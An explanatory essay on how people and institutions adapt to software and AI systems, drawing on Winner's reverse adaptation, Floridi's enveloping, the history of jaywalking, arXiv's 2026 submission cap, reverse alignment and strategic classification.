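# How people come to serve the AI systems that run their institutions

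## What does it mean for people to serve a system built to serve them?

Employers, welfare offices, hospitals and courts do a growing share of their work through software, some of which now uses artificial intelligence (AI), and anyone who deals with these institutions has to deal with the software too. Suppose a woman who works irregular shifts applies online for help with her rent. Where the form asks for her monthly income, she types "between 600 and 900 pounds, depending on shifts". This is more accurate than a single figure would be, but the form rejects it because the field takes only one number. She enters 750, a fair average, and the form rejects that too because it doesn't match the payslip she uploaded. The form finally accepts 820, which she earned last month but may well not earn this month.

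The council bought the form to get rent support to people who need it. As long as it keeps the form for that reason, the form has a service relationship with applicants. In a service relationship, people keep a system because it helps the people it exists to serve achieve their goals. Inversion reverses this relationship, so that people adjust to the system's requirements and those requirements determine what the institution does.

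Both halves of the definition matter. The applicant has adjusted, but whether hers is a case of inversion depends on what the council does next. If a caseworker opens the file, notices the shift pattern and works out the award from a typical month, the applicant has lost ten irritating minutes to the form, but the council is still doing what it set out to do. If instead the award follows automatically from the 820, and she gets too little help in a 600-pound month, a number that happened to fit the field has replaced the facts about her income.

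Saying that people serve a system does not imply that the software has wishes. A vendor or a manager with a budget to defend, for example, may well gain from the arrangement, but people can also end up serving a system without anyone intending it.

### How deep the adjustment goes

At the shallowest level, people change only their behaviour. The applicant learns which entries the form accepts, saves her payslips in the right format and warns her neighbour about the income field. She still wants help with her rent, and she still thinks her first answer was the true one.

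At a deeper level, people begin to judge one another and themselves by different standards. Suppose the council starts to rate its caseworkers by the share of claims that go through without an error message. People come to see a good claim as one that triggers no errors, and a good caseworker as someone who produces such claims. An applicant with a steady wage begins to look more reliable than one who works shifts, although neither applicant's need for support has changed.

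At the deepest level, people change what they want. The housing department's goal for the year is a higher rate of automatic acceptance, staff take pride in it, and nobody in the meeting asks how many tenants kept their homes. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term value capture for the replacement of rich values by a simplified, usually numerical version. Such changes are also behind much of the concern about gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that incremental adoption of AI could permanently remove human influence over the economy, culture and states without any attempt at a takeover. Once people want what a system rewards, they no longer have the complaints that would lead them to press for its repair.

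Changes in behaviour, standards and wants require different evidence. An observer can watch behaviour and can find standards in appraisal forms and job advertisements. Wants are harder to establish. A caseworker who aims for a high acceptance rate because her pay depends on it may have changed only her behaviour. Her employer could find out by no longer tying her pay to the rate and seeing whether she still aims for a high one.

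### Four tests

Applying the definition takes a good deal of judgement, and four questions help. They are a provisional way to sort cases and do not come from the literature.

No system fits everyone, and someone has to bear the burden when it doesn't. The council could pay a clerk to read the unusual cases, or it could leave the work to applicants, who then spend their own evenings on it or give up and lose the money.

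The target is whatever the system checks for or rewards, in this case a single figure that matches a payslip. An applicant cannot change it. A caseworker may not be able to either, and sometimes the department head has to wait for the vendor's next release. The further the power to change the target is from anyone who can see that it is wrong, the stronger the case for calling the arrangement inverted.

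Some people can refuse a system more easily than others. Someone who dislikes a navigation app can buy a paper map. The rent applicant can refuse the form only by going without the rent support. Workers under algorithmic management, where software does all or part of a manager's work, can in principle resign, but how freely they can do so depends on their savings and on the other jobs in town.

One test is whether the original purpose still decides if the institution keeps the system. If there were good evidence that the form leaves eligible tenants without support, a council in a service relationship would repair or scrap it. Another council might keep it because the finance department now relies on its data, the contract has four years to run, or the acceptance rate looks good in the annual report.

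The answers can conflict. An income tax return does badly on cost, control and refusal, because taxpayers do the work, cannot redesign the return and face penalties for ignoring it. Yet a tax authority would presumably replace a return that stopped bringing in the right amount of tax. The return is therefore a burden, possibly a badly designed one, but it belongs to a system that still serves people. For this reason, the test of purpose should weigh most. It is also the hardest to apply, because institutions rarely say why they keep a system, and the clearest evidence (a decision to keep one after it has visibly failed) tends to come late.

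### Adjustments that need not count

People often adapt to tools without serving them. A pianist spends years fitting her hands to a keyboard whose layout she did not choose, and then she can play what she likes. She does this work for her own purposes, she could stop tomorrow, and keyboards remain in use because people can make music on them.

Learning to work with AI can be like this. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (2025), an insider's account of AI in an organisation, treats users' workarounds as a normal part of putting a general-purpose model to use. On this view, such models arrive unfinished and users complete them through their own practices, for instance by converting tables into a form that a language model can process. That seems right where the user decides what the finished arrangement is for. But the paper's subtitle refers to "invisible labour", and nobody budgets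 for work they don't see. If an analyst spends every Friday reformatting tables while her employer credits the software with the saving, she is the one making up for the poor fit between the software and the work, even if the other three tests raise no concern.

Obeying a human boss who uses a tool need not count as serving the tool either. Suppose a restaurant manager draws up the rota with scheduling software and tells a waiter to work on Saturday. The waiter is following the manager's wishes. He can explain that his daughter is getting married that day, and the manager can move the shift. The restaurant may still be a harsh place to work, and falling outside the definition doesn't excuse that. The case is different if the manager cannot move the shift, or will not because head office scores her on how closely she follows the software's rota. She and the waiter then both keep to the rota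 even though they agree it is wrong for this Saturday.

### Winner's account of reverse adaptation

Writers worried about this reversal well before offices had computers. In *Erewhon* (1872), Samuel Butler imagined a country that had destroyed its machines for fear of coming under their rule, an idea he developed from his newspaper article "Darwin among the Machines". In *The Technological Society* (1954, in English 1964), the French scholar Jacques Ellul asked, as Stingl (2019) puts it, what it means to live in a society run by a growing number of technicians. Ivan Illich argued in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) that an enterprise that grows past a certain scale first frustrates its original purpose and then threatens society, as cars did when they created more distance than they helped people cross. He also anticipated the test of refusal, since one of his criteria for a good tool, in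 the excerpts collected as *Illich 1974*, is that its existence obliges nobody to use it.

The political theorist Langdon Winner worked this idea out most fully in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He begins with how most people think of tools. A person has an end in mind, weighs the available instruments, picks one, uses it in the established way, and judges the result against the original end. Winner calls this the straight-line notion of means and ends and thinks it is the exception in practice. In a large technical system, hardly anyone takes part from start to finish. Consumers come in at the last stage and enjoy a product whose purpose and design they had no say in. Others come in at the middle, where all the parts of the system, including the people, have to operate together.

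Winner finds important instances of what he calls reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means", in this middle stage. People who spend their working days meeting norms of speed, efficiency and precise measurement begin to apply them where they would once have thought them out of place. His example is the fashion for speed reading. When reading is measured by the information taken in per minute, Nietzsche's advice to put the book down and take a walk to think about it seems pointless.

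Winner draws partly on Ellul to explain how an end can change without anyone deciding to change it. People assume they know what general ends such as health or mobility involve, so they stop discussing them and work on better means. The available means then come to define the ends. Wanting to get around becomes wanting a car, which becomes a reason to maintain and extend the roads. Winner remarks that he votes for his electricity company's entire network every time he switches on his typewriter.

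Measurement also pushes people to adapt to the system. Any measuring technique registers only some things, and it works only if people present themselves in a form it can register. Winner argues that individuals and institutions must therefore adapt to its requirements "or they cannot be adequately evaluated". His example is the computer-scored school test, which captures only what a pupil can express by filling in squares with a pencil in four hours. He reports that American pupils in their last year of school often spent most of their time practising for the College Board's entrance tests. He quotes an official of the testing organisation, who said teachers were telling it that if the tests did not require writing, schools would not value it and teachers would not demand it.

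The example covers every depth of adjustment, from how pupils spend their year to what their schools care about. The evidence is thin, because Winner gives no figures on pupils' writing and the official was passing on what teachers expected to happen. The remark also suggests a remedy, since a board could push schools back in the other direction by adding an essay to its test. Pupils and teachers could not make that change themselves.

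Winner then turns from individuals to large organisations. In the straight-line picture, outside forces such as customers, regulators and the needs of the public hold a technical system to its purpose. He describes five patterns in which the system instead comes to control those forces.

1. The system controls its markets. Winner follows the economist John Kenneth Galbraith here: a large firm can take over its suppliers or outlets, use its size to dictate prices to smaller firms, or sign long contracts that fix prices and quantities in advance.
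2. It controls or strongly influences the political processes that ostensibly regulate it. Railroads, oil companies and public utilities all did so in the United States, and Winner adds a public body, the Army Corps of Engineers, as one of the best examples.
3. It seeks a new mission to match its capabilities when the old one runs out. After the moon landings the space agency NASA proposed a shuttle, planetary expeditions and colonies on asteroids, and behind each proposal Winner hears the same argument, that the country must not let the team fall apart.
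4. It propagates or manipulates the needs it also serves, largely through advertising. Winner refuses to call such needs false, since people really do have them. His point is that they do not arise independently of the system that satisfies them.
5. It discovers or creates a crisis that justifies its expansion, usually an outside threat or a shortage. Outsiders find the claim hard to check because the organisation may hold nearly all the relevant information. Power companies in the 1970s warned of an energy crisis while they spent millions advertising luxury appliances that used more power.

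By a system, Winner means a large body of people and equipment, with the people "fully present, acting, and thinking". He is therefore not claiming that machines run the world, though the list can sound that way on a quick reading. He compares the situation to a car with someone at the wheel, where the relation between driver and car has become problematic. He does not think the patterns are universal or inherently wrong, and he accepts that ends sometimes govern means, as in the straight-line picture. He hypothesizes that reverse adaptation becomes more important as large systems spread.

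A sceptic will say that all five patterns are ordinary corporate and bureaucratic self-interest, with technology as the backdrop. Winner concedes that economic forces play a part, but he doubts that putting different people in charge would change much. When a whole society depends on the power grid, he argues, any intelligent person running it would have to make much the same decisions. The argument is plausible, but Winner doesn't test it. He mentions that one could work out how much of the US federal budget fits his model, then says that such tests are not his purpose. At least one of his examples also fits the argument poorly. He lists the American supersonic airliner among the projects that organisations promoted as national needs, but Congress had cut off its funding in 1971. Outside control, though weaker than the straight-line picture suggests, was still strong enough to stop a large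 programme.

Angjelin Hila's *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies Winner's idea of reverse adaptation to AI and contrasts it with the common view that people and AI systems form a symbiosis that extends human agency. Hila argues that consumers have to fit their ends to what a system they did not design offers, and that companies can also engineer chatbots to foster emotional dependency. Hila pairs Winner's idea with the philosopher Andy Clark's idea of surroundings that exploit human habits for somebody else's ends, as junk food and advertising do. The two ideas are better kept separate, because a regulator can pursue a party that profits from exploiting an appetite, whereas in Winner's account ends can drift without any such party. Hila also allows that individuals can use AI to pursue their own goals more effectively, so reverse adaptation is one of several possible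 outcomes.

### Floridi's enveloping

In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space within which a robot can work. The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses "enveloping" to mean reshaping an environment so that limited machines can succeed in it. *The Fourth Revolution* (Floridi, 2014) gives the example of dishwashing. Engineers clean plates by putting a closed box around a very simple machine, rather than building a humanoid robot to wash them by hand at the sink. Industrial robots succeed for the same reason. *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* (Floridi, 2016) describes how manufacturers "build artificial environments around them" rather than sending them out into the world to build cars.

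Enveloping used to be confined to places like factories and the insides of dishwashers. Floridi claims that it has spread to everyday life through sensors, tags and machine-readable records, and that people have been doing this for decades without quite noticing. He had already warned in an editorial, *Children of the Fourth Revolution* (Floridi, 2011), that technologies might "constrain us to adjust to them" because that is the best way, or the only way, to make things work. The book explains the mechanism with a parody of a marriage. One spouse does more and more of the housework but is stubborn and intolerant of mistakes. The other is clever, adaptable and increasingly lazy. The household ends up organised around the stubborn spouse, who never planned it, because only the other spouse can adapt.

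In enveloping, the environment changes first, and people's goals may or may not change afterward. A family that stacks its plates to face the dishwasher's jets has changed a habit to suit a machine, but it still wants clean plates and can go back to washing by hand any evening. Floridi wishes his house were friendlier to his robot vacuum cleaner, but he also warns of a future in which people build round rooms and long-legged furniture to suit one. He recommends rejecting the worst distortions, knowingly tolerating others where they matter little or will not last, and designing technologies that require less adaptation.

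An envelope can also protect people. *AI and the path to envelopment* proposes confining AI-powered machines to physical or virtual microenvironments where they can work without harming anyone. It is meant for systems whose inner workings nobody can make transparent, but it requires knowing their training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. A fence around a factory robot, for example, restricts where workers may walk, but few of them would want it removed.

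In the harder cases, people themselves become part of the arrangement. Floridi describes reCAPTCHA, a check that asked website visitors to type out scanned words that computers could not read. By typing them, visitors proved that they were human and also helped to digitise books. This took each of them a few seconds. The rent applicant gives up more, because she has to reshape her account of her own life.

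Part of Floridi's argument is dated. When he wrote, the best conversational programs failed after a question or two, by his own description, and he explained enveloping as people tidying up the world because software could not cope with it untidy. Language models now handle loosely worded text well. A council could have one read "between 600 and 900 pounds, depending on shifts" and pass the range on to a caseworker. If the council's form still requires a single figure, the machine's limits no longer fully explain why.

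## Why do institutions change people to suit the software?

When a person and a program don't fit each other, the person changes, whichever is at fault, because the person can usually change faster. The rent applicant adapted to the form within ten minutes. Changing the form to accept a range of incomes would have taken months, because someone at the council would have had to notice the problem, get a quote from the vendor, find the money and test the new version.

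Floridi's account of enveloping depends on people being more flexible than software, a difference that matters less now that language models can read untidy answers. Where people still have to adapt to the software, the reason is often who pays for what.

### Who pays for a bad form

The numbers in this example are invented. An office receives applications from 50,000 people a year through a form that wastes 30 minutes of each person's time. Repairing the form would cost the office a one-off £400,000. If the office leaves it alone, applicants lose 25,000 hours a year, worth £500,000 at £20 an hour.

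| Cost over five years | In the office's accounts | Borne by applicants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the form | £400,000 | £0 | £400,000 |
| Leave it alone | £0 | £2,500,000 | £2,500,000 |

The repair pays for itself in under ten months when everyone's costs are counted, but it never does in the office's own accounts. The exact value placed on applicants' time makes little difference to the first result, because over five years the repair is worth making as long as an applicant's hour is worth more than £3.20.

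The form can stay in use without anyone being callous. A manager who proposes fixing it must cut £400,000 from something else this year, and colleagues will defend whatever is cut. Each applicant loses about £10 worth of time, too little to campaign over.

The office's calculation changes if the form's faults also cost it money. Suppose one applicant in five telephones for help and each call costs the office £8. That adds £80,000 a year to its spending, and the repair now pays for itself in five years. An office that considers only its own budget will therefore tend to repair the faults that lead to calls. Applicants who give up have the opposite effect. If one in a hundred abandons the form and misses out on £2,000, the office spends £1 million less each year. This saving makes a bad form look cheaper to keep, even if no one intended it.

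### Shared products and the cost of leaving

Many offices buy the same product. If 200 councils use one vendor's form and one of them asks for a better income field, the vendor can fairly reply that the others haven't asked. A £400,000 repair would cost each council £2,000 if they split it, but every council would rather wait for another to pay. Meanwhile, payroll firms adapt by printing the single monthly figure that the form requires, and advice charities publish guides on what to enter. Sharing a form also has benefits. A tenant who moves to another town already knows it, and a repair reaches all 200 councils once someone pays for it.

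Switching products also becomes more expensive over time. Suppose (again with invented figures) that a rival product would save the council £70,000 a year over a five-year contract, or £350,000 in all. After the first year with the old product, switching would cost £200,000, so the council ought to switch. But each further year adds £50,000 to that cost, as records pile up in the old format and staff learn the product's quirks. After the fifth year, switching costs £400,000 and the council is right to stay, although the rival product is as good as before. By then some of the caseworkers will have joined after the office stopped basing awards on a typical month, so they are unlikely to ask for that method. Language models may make it cheaper to convert the records, but they won't shorten the contract or restore the office's knowledge of the earlier method.

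### When competitors adopt

Competition can explain a good deal about private firms, but it cannot explain the council's form, because the council has no rival. Two physiotherapy clinics in one town might each have a receptionist who listens to callers and books them with the right therapist. Booking software would cost less, but patients would have to choose one complaint from a list of twelve. If only one clinic adopts the software, it can cut its fees and take patients from the other. The monthly profits below are invented.

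| | Clinic B keeps its receptionist | Clinic B adopts the software |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinic A keeps its receptionist** | A £20,000, B £20,000 | A £12,000, B £26,000 |
| **Clinic A adopts the software** | A £26,000, B £12,000 | A £17,000, B £17,000 |

Each clinic earns more by adopting, whatever the other does. Once both have adopted, the fee cuts cancel out and each clinic is £3,000 a month worse off than before. Patients pay less, but a man with a bad knee and a bad back now has to pick one of them, and may have to come twice. If the extra trouble outweighs what patients save in fees, everyone except the vendor is worse off, even though each clinic made a sensible decision at every step.

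Competition would spread an improvement if the software were so much cheaper that both clinics earned £23,000 after adopting it, and if patients found it easy to use. The trap also depends on patients seeing the fee before they book but learning only afterwards that the software is hard to use. If they knew both beforehand, some would pay extra for a receptionist, and a clinic that kept one could keep those patients. A professional body could also require every clinic to let patients speak to a person, so that neither clinic had to fear the other's lower costs. Societies that compete with one another may have no such body above them.

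### How American streets became places for cars

The remaking of American city streets between about 1910 and 1930 is a well-documented precedent. In 1910 people walked in the roadway, sold goods there from pushcarts and let their children play in it. *Street Rivals* (2007), by the historian Peter Norton, shows that most city people thought anyone could use the street as long as they didn't endanger others or block their way. The law generally supported them. As late as 1926, a traffic survey for Chicago's Association of Commerce found that the law didn't bar pedestrians from any part of the road, according to Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*.

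The speed that made cars worth buying also made them dangerous to everyone else. Traffic accidents probably killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929. In cities, about three in four of the dead were pedestrians.

One remedy was to change the machine. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a law requiring governors, devices that would shut off a car's engine at 25 miles an hour. Local car interests paid for a massive campaign against the proposal, and voters rejected it by a wide margin. In a survey published in 1926, two out of three police chiefs still favoured governors, though mostly at higher speeds. But the petition had frightened "motordom", as the car interests called themselves, into a wider effort to change what people thought streets were for. Charles Hayes, the president of the Chicago Motor Club, had already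 proposed telling people that "the streets are made for vehicles to run upon."

Pedestrians proved hard to change. Cities painted crosswalks, and most people ignored them. When police in Kansas City tried to keep walkers out of the road, some women hit the officers with their parasols. Judges often sided with the pedestrians, and fines caused resentment, so motor clubs and safety reformers turned to ridicule. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and a jaywalker was someone who did not know how to walk in a city. The earliest use Norton found was in 1909. In Syracuse in 1913, a man in a Santa Claus suit shouted the word at careless pedestrians through a megaphone. San Francisco's safety campaigners pulled people into mock outdoor courts in 1920, and a year later Boy Scouts in Grand Rapids handed out cards explaining that cutting corners had been fine in the days of horses. In a New York safety parade,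 a slow Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown.

Los Angeles made mockery a regular part of enforcing its traffic rules. A traffic commission dominated by car interests hired Miller McClintock, a Harvard doctoral student, to write a code, which took effect in January 1925. It required pedestrians downtown to cross at crosswalks and obey signals. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while radio stations broadcast nightly talks on the new rules. Police then whistled at most offenders instead of fining them, so that passers-by would stare and laugh. In return, the club proposed tunnels to protect children on their way to school, and voters approved the money. Cities across the country copied the code.

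The car industry also tried to influence how accidents were reported. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented nearly all the large manufacturers, gave newspapers blank accident forms, collected the completed ones and sent back statistics with its own conclusions about who was to blame. Before the first forms came back, one of its leaders, George Graham, was already saying that pedestrians caused most accidents. By November 1924 a New York traffic magistrate had noticed that it was fashionable to blame 70 to 90 per cent of accidents on jaywalking.

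Many people went on crossing wherever they liked, but by 1930 most had come to agree that a pedestrian who got in a car's way was a jaywalker. Children learned this at school. In 1925, 1,300 Detroit pupils watched a student jury convict a twelve-year-old of jaywalking and sentence the child to a week of washing blackboards.

Norton denies that this was a natural evolution, a majority's choice or the result of a free market. Other historians disagree. Scott Bottles, for example, concluded from his study of Los Angeles that the public had decided in favour of cars. The Cincinnati vote partly supports Bottles, even allowing for the money behind the campaign. But Cincinnati's voters were only rejecting speed governors, and Norton reports no city that asked its voters whether to give up the roadway.

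The case fits the mechanisms above well. Pedestrians could jump aside more easily than manufacturers could give up speed, and nobody's budget included the pedestrian's longer walk to the corner. One city's code became a shared standard, and cities then spent four decades rebuilding themselves around the car, which made going back very expensive. But the mechanisms leave out the campaign against pedestrians. Fear of fast cars was enough to drive people from the road, but it took organised interests and years of mockery to persuade them that they didn't belong there.

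### arXiv's cap on submissions

On 1 October 2026, arXiv tightened its limits on submissions because of what AI systems can produce. Researchers use this free online repository to share preprints, which are papers posted before a journal has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check each submission before it is posted. Since the change, a researcher may submit only two papers a month and have no more than three active submissions at a time (Gault, 2026).

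*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives arXiv's reasons. Before AI, the work of writing a paper limited how many anyone could submit, and moderators had to restrain only the few people who submitted far more than usual. With AI tools, that work may no longer limit submissions. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

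AI has made papers much easier to write, but volunteers still have to check them, and like the applicants in the worked example, they aren't paid for their time. The cap moves some of the burden from moderators to authors. It also clearly helps people who submit good papers, which can wait days or weeks while moderators deal with bad ones. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a relatively small proportion of authors for much of the strain.

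Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, thinks that last point suggests a rule aimed at those authors. The cap will affect, among others, a laboratory with three papers ready after two years' work and a student posting thesis chapters. Rejected papers count towards the limit, so a moderator's mistake can use up half of an author's monthly allowance. And since the cap applies only to the person who submits, a paper mill (a business that mass-produces papers) can rotate submitters. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do the same. Avasthi wants arXiv to use AI to check the papers, for instance by recomputing their statistics from the underlying data, and to process submissions faster when authors attach their data and code.

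Submissions reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was about 4 per cent more than in September. The cap did not stop the growth in its first month, though submissions might have risen faster without it.

The cap was arXiv's fourth restriction in about a year. According to Gault, arXiv had already stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers (Avasthi says it required peer review first), made new authors find an established author to endorse them, and announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop. These restrictions defend arXiv's original purpose, circulating research worth reading, so arXiv still serves researchers. That could change if the cap outlasted the need for it and researchers came to think of two papers a month as the proper pace of science.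 Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools but, as Avasthi objects, the announcement sets no criteria for lifting it.

### The case for redesigning institutions

If machines can outpace an institution in this way, perhaps the institution should change much more. Weyl, Evans and White argue in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* that societies gain from a powerful technology only when they redesign their institutions around it, and that changing too little is the greater danger. They call this work reverse alignment. Ordinary alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue goals compatible with human values, while reverse alignment prepares societies to use those systems, because even a perfectly aligned system could do serious harm in a legal system or an economy that is not ready for it.

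The economic argument comes from a 2021 article by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, which Weyl and colleagues cite. A general-purpose technology creates broad value only after heavy investment in the new processes, skills and forms of organisation it needs. Electrification is the standard example. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor got a cheaper engine but kept the old factory layout. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve. Measured productivity stagnates or falls at first, because firms put effort into building know-how, most of which isn't counted as output. It rises later, when firms begin to benefit from that know-how.

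On this view, a council that copies its paper form onto a screen has changed the technology without redesigning the service. A redesigned service might, with the tenant's permission, get her actual earnings figures from her employer every month, so that she never has to estimate them. The institution would change a great deal so that the tenant hardly had to. The best reason to take reverse alignment seriously is that refusing to redesign an institution can leave its users to do all the adapting.

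Weyl and colleagues expect neglect to produce three kinds of failure. The first is "productivity without prosperity", in which employers reorganise work faster than people can retrain, bargain or move, so the gains do not reach them. The second is "execution without verification", for which they draw on the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, who argue that when text, images and code cost almost nothing to produce, human time to check them becomes the scarce resource. arXiv's moderators already face this shortage. The third, "capacity without constraint", comes from a chapter by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Sèb Krier, who warn that cheaper monitoring will push bureaucracies towards central control unless rights of appeal and civil liberties advance with it.

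The essay responds to these dangers with five historical precedents. American reformers of the Progressive Era used antitrust enforcement, regulatory agencies and a professional civil service against the industrial trusts. At Bretton Woods, 44 nations created institutions to steady the world economy after depression and war. The engineers of ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, developed an open process for agreeing on technical standards. After protesters occupied its legislature in 2014, Taiwan adopted online tools designed to find statements that opposing groups agree on. India built India Stack, a set of shared digital services that includes biometric identity for more than 1.3 billion people and free instant payments.

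These are mostly success stories, so they cannot show how often redesign fails. Weyl and colleagues do mention one failure, the "smart cities" programmes of the past decade or so, most of which struggled to deliver. They also acknowledge that India Stack had mixed results. Hundreds of millions of people gained access to financial services, but people the identity system failed to recognise could lose food rations or a pension, and these failures fell hardest on low-caste, tribal and migrant communities. Unlike the Progressive reforms, which made powerful organisations answer to the public, India Stack made people prove their identity to a machine, and its errors harmed some of the poorest.

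RadicalxChange's *On Reverse Alignment* describes a meeting in August 2026 with six of the essay's co-authors. One of them, Galen Hines-Pierce, argued that institutions take the shape of their era's dominant "cognitive technology", as hierarchical bureaucracies once matched centralised statistics. According to the account, if he is right, "the neural era's tools already show us the shape to build toward". Winner would have recognised this as reverse adaptation, though the account recommends it as a plan. Some participants objected and wanted to organise in ways that do not depend on advanced computing at all.

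RadicalxChange also cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI would raise American productivity by only 0.66 per cent over a decade, as a sign of what happens when institutions fail to adapt. The forecast is weak support for this claim because Acemoglu made it in 2024, when AI systems were far less capable, and derived it mainly from the share of tasks that AI could profitably take over.

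### Choice and drift

Weyl and colleagues define reverse alignment as a deliberate effort, to distinguish it from the slow accommodation that Winner described. A deliberate redesign has a better claim to be a society's own choice if someone has seriously compared changing the machine with changing the people, and if the people who would have to change had a say. The Los Angeles traffic code was deliberate, but the people who planned it mainly represented car interests, and pedestrians had no organisation to match theirs. Cincinnati's voters did at least get to compare the two options, though one side had far more money to spend on persuading them.

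It also helps if a restriction is temporary. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, stopped accepting most papers about AI in November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), explains that the pause was meant to relieve the moderators and give the server time to write a policy. A group of moderators and steering committee members drafted one, and SocArXiv had written rules after about three months.

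The requirement that tenants have a single monthly income came with the product. Nobody at the rent applicant's council decided on it, and people got used to it. To make a deliberate choice, the office in the worked example would have to count the 25,000 hours, publish them beside the £400,000 and ask applicants what they thought. It might still keep the form as it is, perhaps because it plans to replace the whole product next year, but it would have to defend that decision to the people giving up their evenings.

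## What do people change in order to be read by a machine?

When the rent applicant replaced her range of incomes with a single figure, she made herself more legible. Legibility is the degree to which records capture people and their activities in a form that an institution or machine can process. Institutions demanded legibility centuries before they had computers.

### Scott on legibility

The political scientist James C. Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), describes legibility as a central problem of government. Early rulers knew little about their subjects' land, harvests or even names. An official who didn't know what a village had might demand so much that people fled or revolted, or he might overlook wealth. States therefore replaced complicated local customs with standard ones that a central office could record. Scott compares this to the modern beehive, whose neat vertical frames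 let a beekeeper inspect the colony and take honey without destroying it.

Surnames are one of these standards. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, Scott explains that most Europeans had no permanent surname until at least the fourteenth century. When Florence tried in 1427 to list its inhabitants with their wealth and land, about a third of households in the city gave a second name, compared with a fifth in the smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside. Tuscans knew what the list was for, and it failed largely because they dragged their feet.

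A record can also help the person in it. In Connecticut, people in Durham call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and several other nearby towns also have Durham Roads. These names work for residents, but someone hurt in a crash needs the ambulance crew to know the road as Route 77. The economist Brad DeLong, replying to Scott in Cato Unbound (2010), points out that a state cannot protect people it cannot see. His example is a late Roman landlord, Flavius Apion, whose thugs beat up tenants who displeased him. Apion also headed the emperor's bureaucracy, so better records alone might not have protected the tenants.

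In Scott's more troubling cases, people remake the world to fit the record. In the 1790s France began to tax houses by their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from outside as a rough guide to a house's size. Peasants responded by building and renovating houses with as few openings as possible. The tax lasted until 1917, and Scott says it harmed the health of the rural population for more than a century.

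His best-known example is scientific forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. Officials wanted to know how much revenue a forest would yield each year, so foresters sorted trees into five sizes, estimated the timber in each and counted the trees in sample plots. Their tables left out anything that earned the crown no money, including the fodder, fruit, kindling and medicines that villagers gathered. The foresters then replanted with a single species, all of one age and in straight rows, because such a forest was easier to count and cut. The new forest gave steady yields at low cost for nearly a century, but it had lost the variety of plants and animals that built up its soil. Once the old soil was exhausted, growth fell steeply and disease and storms did more damage.

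Scott chose his cases to illustrate failure, so they can't be used to estimate how often simplification goes wrong. But the forest shows how late the harm can appear, since an inspector in the fiftieth year would have found nothing wrong. Scott thinks large companies simplify at least as drastically as states, because for them simplification has to be profitable.

### Adapting to a guess

A French peasant knew exactly what the assessor would count, but someone who applies for a job through a learned model often does not know what criteria it uses. A learned model is software that derives its criteria from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Those criteria may be a pattern across millions of numbers that even the vendor cannot put into words, and an employer who can describe them may keep them secret to prevent cheating. Applicants then have to guess the criteria and adapt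 to their guess.

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a survey experiment with 1,919 job seekers, 74.9 per cent said that AI had already evaluated them and another 12.6 per cent weren't sure. People share their guesses about how these systems work. Self-published romance authors, for example, used private chat groups to work out how to game Amazon's book recommendations.

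The tenant could see that the form took only one number, so she knew what to change and what to complain about. An applicant facing a hidden rule knows neither, and she may change something that makes no difference, or that counts against her, and never find out.

### The cost of a higher bar

Strategic classification is the mathematical study of how people change their features to get a better decision from a classifier, a rule that sorts cases into groups such as "accept" and "reject". The basic model assumes that the applicant knows the rule, though in practice she usually knows less. Acceptance is worth 1 to her, and changing her features from x to x′ has a cost of c(x, x′). She makes the change if it gets her accepted and the cost is no more than 1.

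Suppose an institution judges applicants by a single score. Those who start at 1.0 or above are qualified, and those who start lower are not. Raising the score costs 2 per unit and does not make an applicant better qualified. If the institution sets its bar at the fair threshold of 1.0, an applicant who starts at 0.5 can reach it for 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is exactly what getting in is worth to them. Everyone who starts at 0.5 or above therefore gets in, including the unqualified applicants who started below 1.0.

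The institution then raises the bar to 1.5. An unqualified applicant at 0.9 would now have to pay 1.2 to reach it, so she gives up. Only people who start at 1.0 or above still find it worthwhile to reach the bar, so every decision is correct again.

| Starting score | Qualified? | Bar at 1.0 | Bar at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | No | Pays 0.6 and gets in | Would have to pay 1.6, so stays out |
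| 1.0 | Yes | Gets in free | Pays 1.0 and gets in |
| 1.2 | Yes | Gets in free | Pays 0.6 and gets in |
| 1.5 | Yes | Gets in free | Gets in free |

The applicant at 1.0 was already qualified, but proving it now uses up the whole value of being accepted. Her loss is not included in the institution's accuracy figures, which are perfect.

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden as the minimum cost of the changes a qualified person needs to make to be accepted, averaged over all qualified people. If the qualified applicants in the example have scores spread evenly from 1.0 to 2.0, raising the bar increases the social burden from 0 to 0.25, a quarter of the value of acceptance.

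The main theorem generalises the example. An institution that ignores gaming will choose the bar that would be most accurate if nobody changed anything. Milli and colleagues prove that if the institution becomes more accurate by guarding against gaming, the social burden must rise, and that the bar that is most accurate once people game it imposes the heaviest burden worth considering. They assume that looking like a better prospect takes people more money or effort, and that looking like a worse one takes none. An institution can also choose a bar in between and tolerate some gaming. A university might stop asking for a test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars if the scores barely improve its decisions.

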